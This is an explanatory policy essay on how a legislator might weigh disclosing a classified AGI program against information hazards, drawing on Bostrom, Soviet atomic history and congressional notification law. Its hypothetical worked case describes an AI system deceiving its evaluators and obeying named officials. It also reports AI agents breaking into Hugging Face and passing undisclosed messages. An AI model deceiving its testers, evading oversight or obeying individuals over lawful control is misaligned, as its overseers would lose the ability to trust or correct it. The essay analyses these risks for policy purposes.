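# Disclosing a Secret AGI Program: How Legislators Can Weigh Public Warning Against Information Hazards

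## The decision a legislator would face

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A government might try to build one in a classified program, meaning that only people with clearance and a need to know may be told of its existence or content. In the United States, those people would probably include a few elected legislators. One of them could learn in a closed briefing that the program exists and is dangerous, while colleagues and voters know neither.

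Telling the public about a secret AGI program could bring scrutiny and perhaps a halt. It could also push rival states to start or speed up their own programs, or spread a technique that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, whether the information is a bare idea or a working design. Because the term covers only true information, a legislator must also worry about the separate harm of garbling a technical briefing.

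The situation has a precedent in 1949, when a US senator revealed work on the hydrogen bomb. Members of Congress have some legal power to release secrets, though its extent is contested. The question here is whether a member who could reveal a secret AGI program should do so.

### What a classified AGI program could be

A secret program could take two forms. In one, the state runs its own laboratory, where it hires the researchers, owns the computers and guards the building, much as it did in the Manhattan Project. In the other, the state imposes secrecy on a company's work. The company's engineers continue that work with security clearances, under a government contract and largely on the company's machines.

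The best-known public proposal for a program of this kind mixes the two. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Private firms would do much of the work. The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority grade in defense purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They did not say that the program should be secret, though their comparison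 to the Manhattan Project suggests it.

The commission's definition of AGI combines two different standards. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then added that these would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. A legislator might hear a similar definition in a briefing, and an official who tells a senator that a program "has AGI" could mean either that it matches people across the board or that it beats the best of them at everything.

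Secrecy can protect less if an existing company runs the program, because engineers will have learned much about the company's methods before any contract made them secret, and some will have left for competitors. A state laboratory starting from nothing could hide more, but it would have to find people and chips, and both are scarce enough that others could notice the search.

As of early December 2026, no classified AGI program appears to be publicly known in the United States or elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-kept secret program would look much the same from outside as no program at all.

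### Who in Congress would hear of it

The answer depends mostly on which agency runs the program.

If an intelligence agency runs the program, the natural audience for a disclosure is the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that federal law requires the president to keep these committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones. It is debatable whether building an AI system is an "intelligence activity," and the agency running the program would be the one to argue that it isn't.

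Legislation from 1980 let the president limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to a smaller group of eight members when extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests make that essential (Erwin, 2013, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). This "Gang of Eight" consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs and ranking minority members (the senior members from the smaller party) of the two intelligence committees. The statute provides this procedure for covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US role, so research inside the United States does not obviously qualify.

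Presidents have not always kept to the statutory groups, however. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* compares the eight with a smaller group, the four intelligence committee leaders, whose briefings arose from practice rather than statute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, the Bush administration told only those four when it first notified Congress of its warrantless surveillance program. The legal categories are therefore only a rough guide to who would hear of an AGI program.

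The closest fit is probably the Pentagon's special access program, a classified project with stricter access rules than its classification level alone would require. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 119*, bars the Pentagon from starting such a program until 30 days after it notifies the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber. The statute also requires a yearly report to those committees by March 1, according to the official copy on govinfo. But the Secretary of Defense may omit information from that report, case by case, after determining that including it would harm national security. The omitted information and the reason for omitting it then go only to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee.

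A nearly identical rule covers the official in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which are an obvious place for a state-run AGI program. Unlike the first rule, it also lets the official waive the advance notice and the 30-day wait (FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 2426*), so a program could be under way before the full committees had heard of it.

In the narrowest cases, about ten of the 535 members of Congress would know about the program. They would hold their positions because of seniority and party, and no rule selects them for the ability to judge whether a claim about machine learning is sound. In ordinary oversight, staff, outside experts and colleagues who ask different questions partly make up for this. A member who hears of a program under a waiver may have little of that help, and asking for more would itself disclose a little about the program.

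### Washington in late 2026

Congress spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about AI dangers, nearly all of them from private companies. On September 14 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* lists his three subjects as the testing of frontier AI systems, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. A secret government program was not among them. Still, Schumer was a member of the Gang of Eight by virtue of his post, and he asked for a wider audience than the small groups that usually hear the worst news.

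A narrower briefing shows how easily such access can be delayed. Brugger's *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed* describes an email to members of the Senate Commerce Committee after the November midterm elections. The briefing topics it listed included what the federal government knew of "non-public loss-of-control events", incidents in which AI systems act outside their developers' control. The email's example was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, postponed the briefing, and senators outside the notified groups depend on a chair to schedule one before they learn of such incidents.

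The executive branch was drawing AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. On October 4 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its stated task is to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The names of the force and of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office are not evidence of an AGI project, because the administration now officially uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Pentagon gave its existing AI office that name in November, and its programs carried on as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

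The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, until about the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton called incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such a duty would bring bad news from companies to the executive branch. If the executive branch were itself the developer, the reports would go to the people with the most reason to keep them secret.

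The voluntary safety accord that six companies signed in September has a similar gap. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. These milestones all concern the companies' own models, not a system that the government might be building for itself.

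Other parts of federal policy were unclassified but still hidden from the public. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted answers about industry's influence on the administration's AI regulatory framework, which had not yet been published. An unpublished draft is far less sensitive than a classified program, so a senator deciding whether to leak the draft would face a much easier choice.

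Some critics think Congress had already come to rely too much on closed meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point to the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer organized after taking up the subject in 2023. They argue that the secrecy kept the press and public from testing what technology executives told senators, and that it helped prevent legislation that might have followed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for the failure. The forums dealt with ordinary policy, so the argument does not apply directly to a program with real secrets. But senators who hear from one side in private would still have a hard time knowing what that side left out.

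The opposing argument was that the United States was in a race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who belongs to the Gang of Eight by virtue of his office, said in September that rushed regulation would cause the United States to lose it, and Trump said much the same. A legislator who disclosed an American AGI program would face that objection almost immediately.

Membership of the small groups will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and new chairs take over. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, which Cruz opposes and several incoming Democratic chairs have not committed to supporting. The new committee would give worried members an obvious place to take their concerns, but it would not automatically receive notice of special access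 programs, because the statutes require that notice to go to the defense committees.

### The worked case

This case is invented, and no source describes such a briefing. A US senator is the ranking minority member of one of the defense committees. The Pentagon is running a special access program in which a company's engineers work at a government site. It has withheld the program's details from the full committees, so the senator hears about the program in a closed session, with no aide present, and cannot take notes away. The senator learns six facts in the session.

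1. The program exists, and it has a budget, which the briefers state.
2. The program's AI system now does most of its own AI research. People still set goals and check some results, but the pace of the work no longer depends mainly on how many researchers the program can hire.
3. A particular training method made that advance possible. The briefers sketch it, and an expert who heard the sketch would know what to try.
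4. The system twice deceived its evaluators, the staff who test it for dangerous behavior, and nobody reported this upward. The senator knows only because a technical briefer mentioned it when answering a question.
5. The program occupies a particular site, which has a weakness in its security.
6. Its developers built the system to obey a few named officials. Its obedience is to those individuals, whatever office they hold and whatever the law requires.

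These facts point to three separate dangers. The first is loss of control. The system deceives the people testing it while helping to build its successor, and the officials with authority to stop the work have not heard about the deception. The second is that the system obeys named officials and could carry out orders that soldiers or civil servants might refuse. This would be alarming even if the system passed every safety test, and arguably more so, because it would then carry out those orders more reliably. The third is theft or sabotage, because the site's security has a gap. Announcing the gap would make both more likely until someone fixes it.

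The senator also lacks a lot of information. The account of the deceptions rests on one remark from one person. That remark could describe a system deliberately hiding its abilities or a badly designed test that rewarded misleading answers, and a senator without a technical aide may not know which questions would distinguish them. Nobody in the room said whether a rival state has found the same training method, or how close private companies are to it. The senator also does not know whether the president is aware of the arrangement with the named officials or is party to it.

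The senator could find out some of this by asking, but the questions would show the program's managers what had caught the senator's attention. The senator could also disclose some of the six facts without the others. A statement about the deceptions need not name the site, and a private conversation with the committee's chair, who had the same right to a briefing, might reveal nothing the chair didn't already know. The senator can speak later but cannot take back a disclosure, which is a reason to go slowly, though delay also carries risks when the system does most of its own research.

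## Sorting the facts by the harm each could do

The six facts in the worked case would help different people do different kinds of harm if they became public. A legislator who treats the whole briefing as one secret will probably either withhold a warning that was safe to release or disclose a technique along with it.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorted harmful truths by the form in which the information is conveyed and by its effect. He did not assess how common or serious each harm is, or how it compares with the information's benefits. His categories can therefore help a senator notice a danger, but they aren't enough to decide whether to accept it.

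### How a true fact can do harm

A data hazard is a risk created by the spread of specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In an AGI program, the equivalents would include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system), a training method detailed enough to copy, and a gap in a building's security. Anyone who obtains such data can skip some of the work that went into producing them.

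An idea hazard comes from a general idea without a detailed specification. Bostrom notes that the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs. The size of the hazard depends a lot on who hears the idea. An expert might learn what to try next from one sentence about how the program trains its system, even if that sentence would mean nothing to most voters.

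An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. People who want to do harm have a huge number of options, and pointing to a potent one shortens their search. AI researchers have published many training ideas. A senator who named the one that worked would reveal no new technique, but other laboratories could stop spending money on the rest.

Bostrom's template hazard is a looser category, covering the risk from presenting a model for others to imitate. His main example is a bad role model, but he also mentions processes and organizational structures that a competitor might copy. An AI system that obeys a few named people is a template in this sense, because a ruler elsewhere could hear about it and order a similar one without knowing any of the engineering.

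A signaling hazard arises when words or actions indirectly reveal a hidden quality of the person or organization behind them. If a government doubles the guard around an ordinary office building, observers learn that something inside is valuable. Concern about signaling can also keep a legislator quiet. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid topics that attract crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. A senator who announces that the Pentagon has a secret AGI program runs much the same risk.

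(Bostrom also lists an evocation hazard, which comes from vivid presentation. It bears on how to word a warning more than on which facts to include.)

His sorting by effect adds a distinction that matters for AGI. An enemy hazard is information that makes an enemy stronger and so more threatening. A development hazard comes from progress itself, whoever makes it, for example because a technology tends to cause severe accidents. A training method that yields deceptive systems would probably be both. A leak would strengthen a rival that obtained it, and even a leak to a close ally would add one more laboratory running a system that it might not control.

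### Three questions to ask of each fact

The senator can turn these categories into a rough estimate of harm by asking who could use a fact, how much time or work it would save them, and whether they already know it.

The answer to the question about users needs to be more specific than "America's adversaries," because different facts are useful to different people. A thief or saboteur with no knowledge of AI could use a weakness in a site's security, but only a laboratory with enough chips and skilled staff could use a training method. Some users would do good with what they learned, such as other developers who could check their own systems for the kind of deception that the program's evaluators missed.

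How much time a fact saves depends on what is holding its user back, as the Soviet atomic project shows. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. For an AGI program, the scarce material would probably be advanced chips. A rival with plenty of chips might gain a lot from learning the training method, while one without them would gain little at first.

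The question of what others already know must be answered separately for each audience, because a government can keep a secret from its own citizens but not from its rival. Holloway describes agents' reports addressed to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, saying that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July 1945. The reports gave the wrong day and an expected yield of five kilotons, but almost no American voter knew as much as they contained.

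A senator can combine the answers in a crude calculation. Suppose a rival laboratory would need 18 months to find the training method on its own, and the senator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the laboratory already has it. Disclosure would then save the laboratory an average of 12 months, which is two thirds of 18. These numbers are invented, and a real senator would have trouble defending any specific estimate, but the calculation still shows which missing fact matters most. If the chance that the rival already has the method were nine in ten, the average saving would fall to under two months.

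Even then, some harm might remain. Bostrom warns against assuming that further discussion of a public idea is harmless, because discussion makes the idea more prominent.

### Why existence alone can be hazardous

Revealing that an AGI exists could help others build one, even if the disclosure describes none of its parts. Before anyone has succeeded, the head of a research program must divide money among approaches that may all fail. Each early failure is a reason to stop, because it may mean the goal is out of reach. Credible news of success elsewhere removes that possibility. The head of the program still doesn't know which approach works, but can justify a larger budget and keep funding the work through more failures. If the news includes even a hint about the approach, the search also gets shorter. Bostrom uses the nuclear bomb to illustrate the general point that merely showing something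 is possible could make a successful copy more likely.

The Soviet bomb is the obvious test of how much a rival gains from knowing that a weapon is possible, but nobody can say how much of the Soviets' speed came from that knowledge alone. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books notes that Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that the bomb would work. They tested one four years after their crash program began, about as long as the Americans had taken, even though the war had devastated their country. But they also had designs from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and the Smyth Report, a public account of the American project.

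The order of events is more informative. According to the museum's interview with Holloway, a British report saying that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941. Soviet officials did not act on it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Beria suspected a trap. A small research project followed in 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another.

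The Soviet effort was thus modest when it rested on secret reports that others were trying to build a bomb, and it became enormous just after Hiroshima publicly proved that they had succeeded. Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had the weapon and would use it, so it raised fear and technical confidence at the same time. The two can also occur separately. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* found that American decisions and tests made the later Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb more urgent, although the early American designs that Fuchs passed on did not lead to a workable weapon.

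For the senator, revealing that an AGI program exists is therefore a different disclosure from revealing that it has succeeded. In the worked case, the first fact is that the government is trying to build AGI, and the second is that an important part of the attempt has worked.

### What Flyorov learned from missing papers

Silence can also reveal a secret program. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split without an outside trigger. During the war he served in an air force unit and tried to follow uranium research in his spare time. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, though they had published them regularly before the war. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were building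 an atomic bomb; the United States was indeed building one.

Flyorov wrote a series of letters about this to scientists and officials. In his April 1942 letter to Stalin, he urged the Soviet Union to resume nuclear research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

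The evidence that American secrecy started the Soviet bomb project is weak, though the story is often told that way. According to the museum's profile of Flyorov, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The claim that the letters were essential to the government's decision rests on the recollections of Sergei Kaftanov, the science official who was one of their recipients. The wording of the letters also needs care, since the historian German Goncharov published an article in 2000 about distorted versions of them.

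According to The New York Review of Books, the letter by itself probably made no difference, since Stalin also had the British report and intelligence about a German project. The State Committee of Defence issued its order, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), on September 28, more than five months after the letter. The order required the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, but it did not call for building a bomb.

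Flyorov did not get the idea of a bomb, or his design for one, from the missing papers. He had already pressed for research on fast chain reactions in a talk to Academy specialists in December 1941, and he had sketched a bomb that brought two pieces of uranium together very quickly. He inferred from the lack of papers that other people were serious about the idea, and this made him more insistent.

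The case does show that a capable outsider can detect a secret program from the absence of ordinary activity. So even if a senator says nothing, rivals may notice that well-known researchers have stopped publishing, or that a supplier has a large customer it won't name. This inference would probably be harder for AI today than it was for fission in 1942. Physicists then published almost everything, so a gap stood out. AI companies already keep many methods to themselves for commercial reasons, so a missing paper could be due to either a state secret or a product launch.

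Heavy-handed efforts to hide something can reveal more than quiet ones. Bostrom argues that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### A warning that reached al-Qaeda

The opposite mistake is to publicize a danger so widely that people who want to cause harm decide to pursue it. The best-known example comes from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said it came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. It held a message to Atif about biological and chemical weapons, dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then one of the group's senior leaders. Al-Zawahiri wrote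 that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", as quoted in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. He said the enemy had done so by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make such weapons simply, from easily available materials.

René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who wrote the article, suggest he may have had US defense secretary William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan.

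This is close to a written admission of an attention hazard, which is rare. It doesn't prove that the warnings caused the program. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The group's formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The warnings may have turned an existing ambition toward biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri may also have been giving a colleague a convenient reason for something he already wanted to do.

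The program also achieved little. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. A second attempt under a new manager ended when the invasion in late 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory. Attention had pointed the group in a direction, but the group lacked the people and materials to get very far. A rival state with its own AI laboratories would have more of both, so a similar pointer might be worth much more to it.

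Al-Zawahiri's wording suggests that a warning is more dangerous when it reveals that a weapon is easy to make, because that was the enemy's concern that caught his attention. A senator who told the public that a secret program had found a cheap shortcut to AGI would repeat that mistake. It would be safer to say that the program's managers do not know what their system did during testing, since this describes a danger without suggesting that AGI is cheap or easy to build.

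### The cost of keeping too much back

Silence can also do harm, though after these cases a cautious senator may want to treat every fact as hazardous. That harm is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the reform that would have followed a disclosure. Bostrom's paper catalogues reasons for caution, yet he says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it didn't exist. He thinks ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

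Secrecy can also serve the people who impose it. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to classified information and naturally see publication as a threat to the nation. Kantrowitz also claimed that openness, at least in peacetime, produces better military results even when only one side practices it. The Soviet use of Fuchs's designs counts against this claim. His point about motives is easier to accept, since in the worked case secrecy about the named officials protects them whether or not it protects the country.

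Secrecy can also lead to bad advice. The New York Review of Books recounts that when Stalin was deciding in 1942 whether to resume nuclear research, his government consulted several scientists without telling them what its spies had found. Experts can't correct an error in evidence they haven't seen. The senator has a related problem, because he or she has the evidence but no expert to assess it.

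Sometimes the danger comes from releasing only part of the truth, and Bostrom says the best response may then be to release more of it. A rival that learned only that the AGI program existed might assume it was going well and hurry to catch up. If the rival also learned that the system had deceived its own evaluators, it would have a reason to slow down and check its own work. Whether it would do so depends on how states respond to each other.

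### The six facts compared

The entries below are judgments. A technical adviser who knew the field could change several of them, especially in the last two columns.

| Fact | Main hazard | Likely user | Time or work saved | Likely already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program exists, with a stated budget | Idea and signaling | Rival governments | Little technical work; could speed a decision to fund a program | Rivals may suspect it; confirmation and the budget may be new |
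| 2. The system does most of its own AI research | Idea: proof that this works | Rival states and AI companies | Perhaps months, for a laboratory unsure whether to try | The idea, yes; the success, uncertain |
| 3. The training method | Data if detailed, idea if sketched | Any laboratory with enough chips and staff | Possibly the most of any fact | Unknown to the senator, and worth finding out |
| 4. The system twice deceived its evaluators | Slight signaling | Few hostile users; other developers and overseers could use it for safety | Almost none | The possibility, yes; these incidents, probably not |
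| 5. The site and its security weakness | Data | Spies, thieves and saboteurs | A lot of reconnaissance; a theft could save years | The site, perhaps; the weakness, probably not |
| 6. The system obeys named officials | Template; the names are data | Rulers who want the same control; spies interested in the officials | Little, unless the method comes too | The idea, yes; the arrangement, probably not |

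Facts 4 and 6 provide most of the warning, and a rival engineer would learn almost nothing from them about how to build the system. Voters need no technical training to see why it matters that a system deceived the people testing it and that nobody told their superiors. A full account of the deceptions would still carry some hazard, because it could show how the evaluators run their tests or how capable the system is. If the single remark behind fact 4 was wrong, disclosing it would raise a false alarm.

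Fact 6 combines two facts. The warning is that the system obeys particular individuals, whatever the law requires. The second fact is who those individuals are, and disclosing their names would show a foreign intelligence service whom to blackmail or impersonate to command the system. The warning would still convey most of the alarm without the names. Holding those individuals accountable will eventually require the names, but an investigator with a clearance could receive them in private.

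Facts 3 and 5 are the reverse. The public could do nothing useful with the training method, since even most legislators couldn't judge whether it was dangerous, but a competent laboratory could start work on it the next morning. The security weakness is similar until someone fixes it, so the senator should report it at once to someone who can. Once it is fixed, revealing it would mostly cause embarrassment. The address of the site would stay sensitive for longer.

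Facts 1 and 2 are the hard ones because the warning depends on them. The senator can't tell the public that a secret government AI deceived its testers without revealing that the program exists. The senator can leave out the budget, which indicates how serious the government is but adds little about the danger. Revealing the program would confirm rivals' suspicions, which is of some value to them, although the congressional commission's open call in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-style race to AGI had already given them reason to suspect one.

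Fact 2 explains why the matter is urgent. Congress might have years to investigate if people still did most of the research, but a system that speeds up its own development could leave much less time. However, Fact 2 is also the strongest evidence in the briefing that a difficult approach works. Bostrom was already writing about self-enhancing machine intelligence in 2011, so the new information would be that it works and that the government has it now.

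The senator could state this fact less precisely, for example by saying that the system is helping to develop its successor without saying how much of the work it does. Rivals might still work out how much by combining the statement with other clues. How much they would gain depends mainly on how close the leading companies and foreign laboratories are to the same result. Releasing fact 2 would do little harm if several of them had already shown that result in public, but it could be nearly as dangerous as releasing the method itself if the program was well ahead of everyone.

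## Judging what a public warning would achieve

Even if a warning gives rivals little help, it won't make anyone safer unless someone with power over the program reacts in time. Before accepting any of the harms of disclosure, the senator needs some idea of who could act and how long they would take to do so.

### Who would have to act, and how soon

A warning could lead outside experts to check the program's safety claims. Experts who had only read the news could suggest questions, but to find out whether the system deceived anyone, they would need the test records and probably the system itself. The program's managers control both, so the Secretary of Defense, the president or a committee willing to issue a subpoena would have to make them cooperate. The experts would also have to do the check before the system finishes building its successor, because the results might not hold for the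 new version.

A majority in Congress could stop the program or limit its funding. Ordinary legislation must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Refusing new money is easier in principle, but the program's budget is probably part of a defense bill that few members would vote down, and the next such bill could be most of a year away. Publicity can also make a government more likely to proceed, as it may have in 1949, when the senator's disclosure pressured President Truman to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

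Exposure might deter officials who plan to misuse a system that obeys them personally, but only if they believe that an inspector general, a prosecutor or their own subordinates would act against them. This is plausible only while the officials still need other people's cooperation, so the warning would have to come before the system could do the work alone. The warning could also backfire if the officials expected to be punished anyway and decided to act first.

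An agreement with other states to limit such systems would probably take longest. Heads of government would have to negotiate it, and each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying. The agreement would have to take effect before either side had a system so capable that its government no longer saw any reason to agree.

In the worked case, nobody told the senator how long the system needs to produce its next version. If the answer is three months, only an order from the executive branch or action by a very determined committee could come in time. If it is two years, Congress could pass a law. The senator should ask, and can do so fairly safely, since anyone overseeing a defense program would want to know its schedule.

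### Kokotajlo's argument against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that secrecy makes an AGI project more dangerous. He was thinking mainly of a company working with the White House, but most of his premises apply to a government program too.

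Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide it. He guessed that companies were already waiting three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and he expected them to wait longer once their systems could speed up research. Project leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and a forced halt. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. He also expects project leaders to tell the president early, since a president who has helped to guard the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Probably nobody else in government could stop the project without the president's approval. This is a serious problem for the senator, who doesn't know whether the president is party to the arrangement with the named officials.

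Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the system can be trusted, and a similarly small group to decide which of their concerns to act on. Kokotajlo compares this to when some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally high-stakes arguments in an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House could bring in outside experts, but each one would add to the risk of a leak.

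He thinks these people would probably make a catastrophic mistake. Some faults in an AI system don't interfere with developers' efforts to find them, but others cause the system to hide the fault or resist repair. If a system is more capable than its makers and has broad permissions, one fault of the second kind could be enough to cause a catastrophe. His evidence for this is thin, and he says he is unsure. A footnote gives rough odds, totaling 45 percent, for five ways a system could turn out misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones people needed it to have. The footnote assigns another 50 percent to two categories it doesn't define, so it is hard to tell how likely he thinks a bad outcome is.

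Later events give the premise some support. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten members of Congress noted that OpenAI was unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September 29, 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI was under much more outside scrutiny than a classified program would be.

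Kokotajlo also considers what happens if the developers get everything right. A tiny group would then control a safe and obedient system more powerful than anything before it. Its members might fear being tried for reckless decisions they had made and ask the system how to avoid a trial. The arrangement described in the senator's sixth fact would make this easy.

He also favors openness because he expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out about an American project whether or not the American public does, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. And he thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking the system.

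He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and he wants scientists to be able to study them and criticize the safety case, which is the developer's written argument that a system is safe. He doesn't want developers to publish everything, and the model weights would stay secret. One of his proposals is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models that a company is still using only internally.

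Outsiders sometimes find what insiders miss or don't report. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that six research groups found in September that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites, none previously disclosed. But Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would have access to the models, while a senator's warning would give outsiders only a few sentences about two incidents. Many people would then want to check the system, but at first none of them could. This is the biggest gap between his argument and the senator's decision. He was recommending commitments and rules for companies to follow in advance, and he did not discuss whether a legislator should break secrecy once a program exists.

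Kokotajlo used to believe that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would produce an intense race, won by someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of any announcement. He also came to see that releasing the weights and code was not the only alternative to secrecy. And he had assumed that the answer to a power grab was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position. Someone who still believes that an announcement would make rivals speed up has reason to keep his earlier view.

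### The case for a guarded project

The opposing case starts from many of the same fears. Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how the United States could build a system far more capable than humans at all tasks without China stealing or crippling it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they concluded that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the United States therefore has no lead until it secures the labs.

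Supporters of a national project expect whoever first builds and controls superintelligence to gain a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. The project would need a new data center with security built in from the start, and it would have to work alongside intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. Some of these preparations take years. On this view, a public fight that halted the program could lose the country time it would not get back, and foreign spies would learn from it which people and buildings to focus on.

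But the program in the worked case falls well short of what the Gladstone report calls for. Harris and Harris want oversight comparable to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. They also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and say a project would have to take that into account when deciding what to build and when. In the worked case, the system obeys a few named officials, and the program's managers don't know that it deceived its testers. A senator who agreed with the whole report would still have reason to intervene, though probably in private.

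A warning could go wrong, as one of their interviews suggests. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon adopt commercial technology, said that if legislators knew how compromised one AI lab might be, they would have a significant appetite to "shut this all down". By their account, he meant moving the risky research out of insecure companies, not ending it. Members of Congress who heard the senator's warning might react the same way and demand more guards and fewer people with access, which would leave even fewer people to check the system.

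### Do rivals already know?

Both arguments depend on the claim that China can already see what happens inside American AI labs. Kokotajlo infers that secrecy mostly keeps information from Americans, while the Gladstone report infers that the labs need much better security. The claim therefore needs testing before the senator relies on it to support either conclusion.

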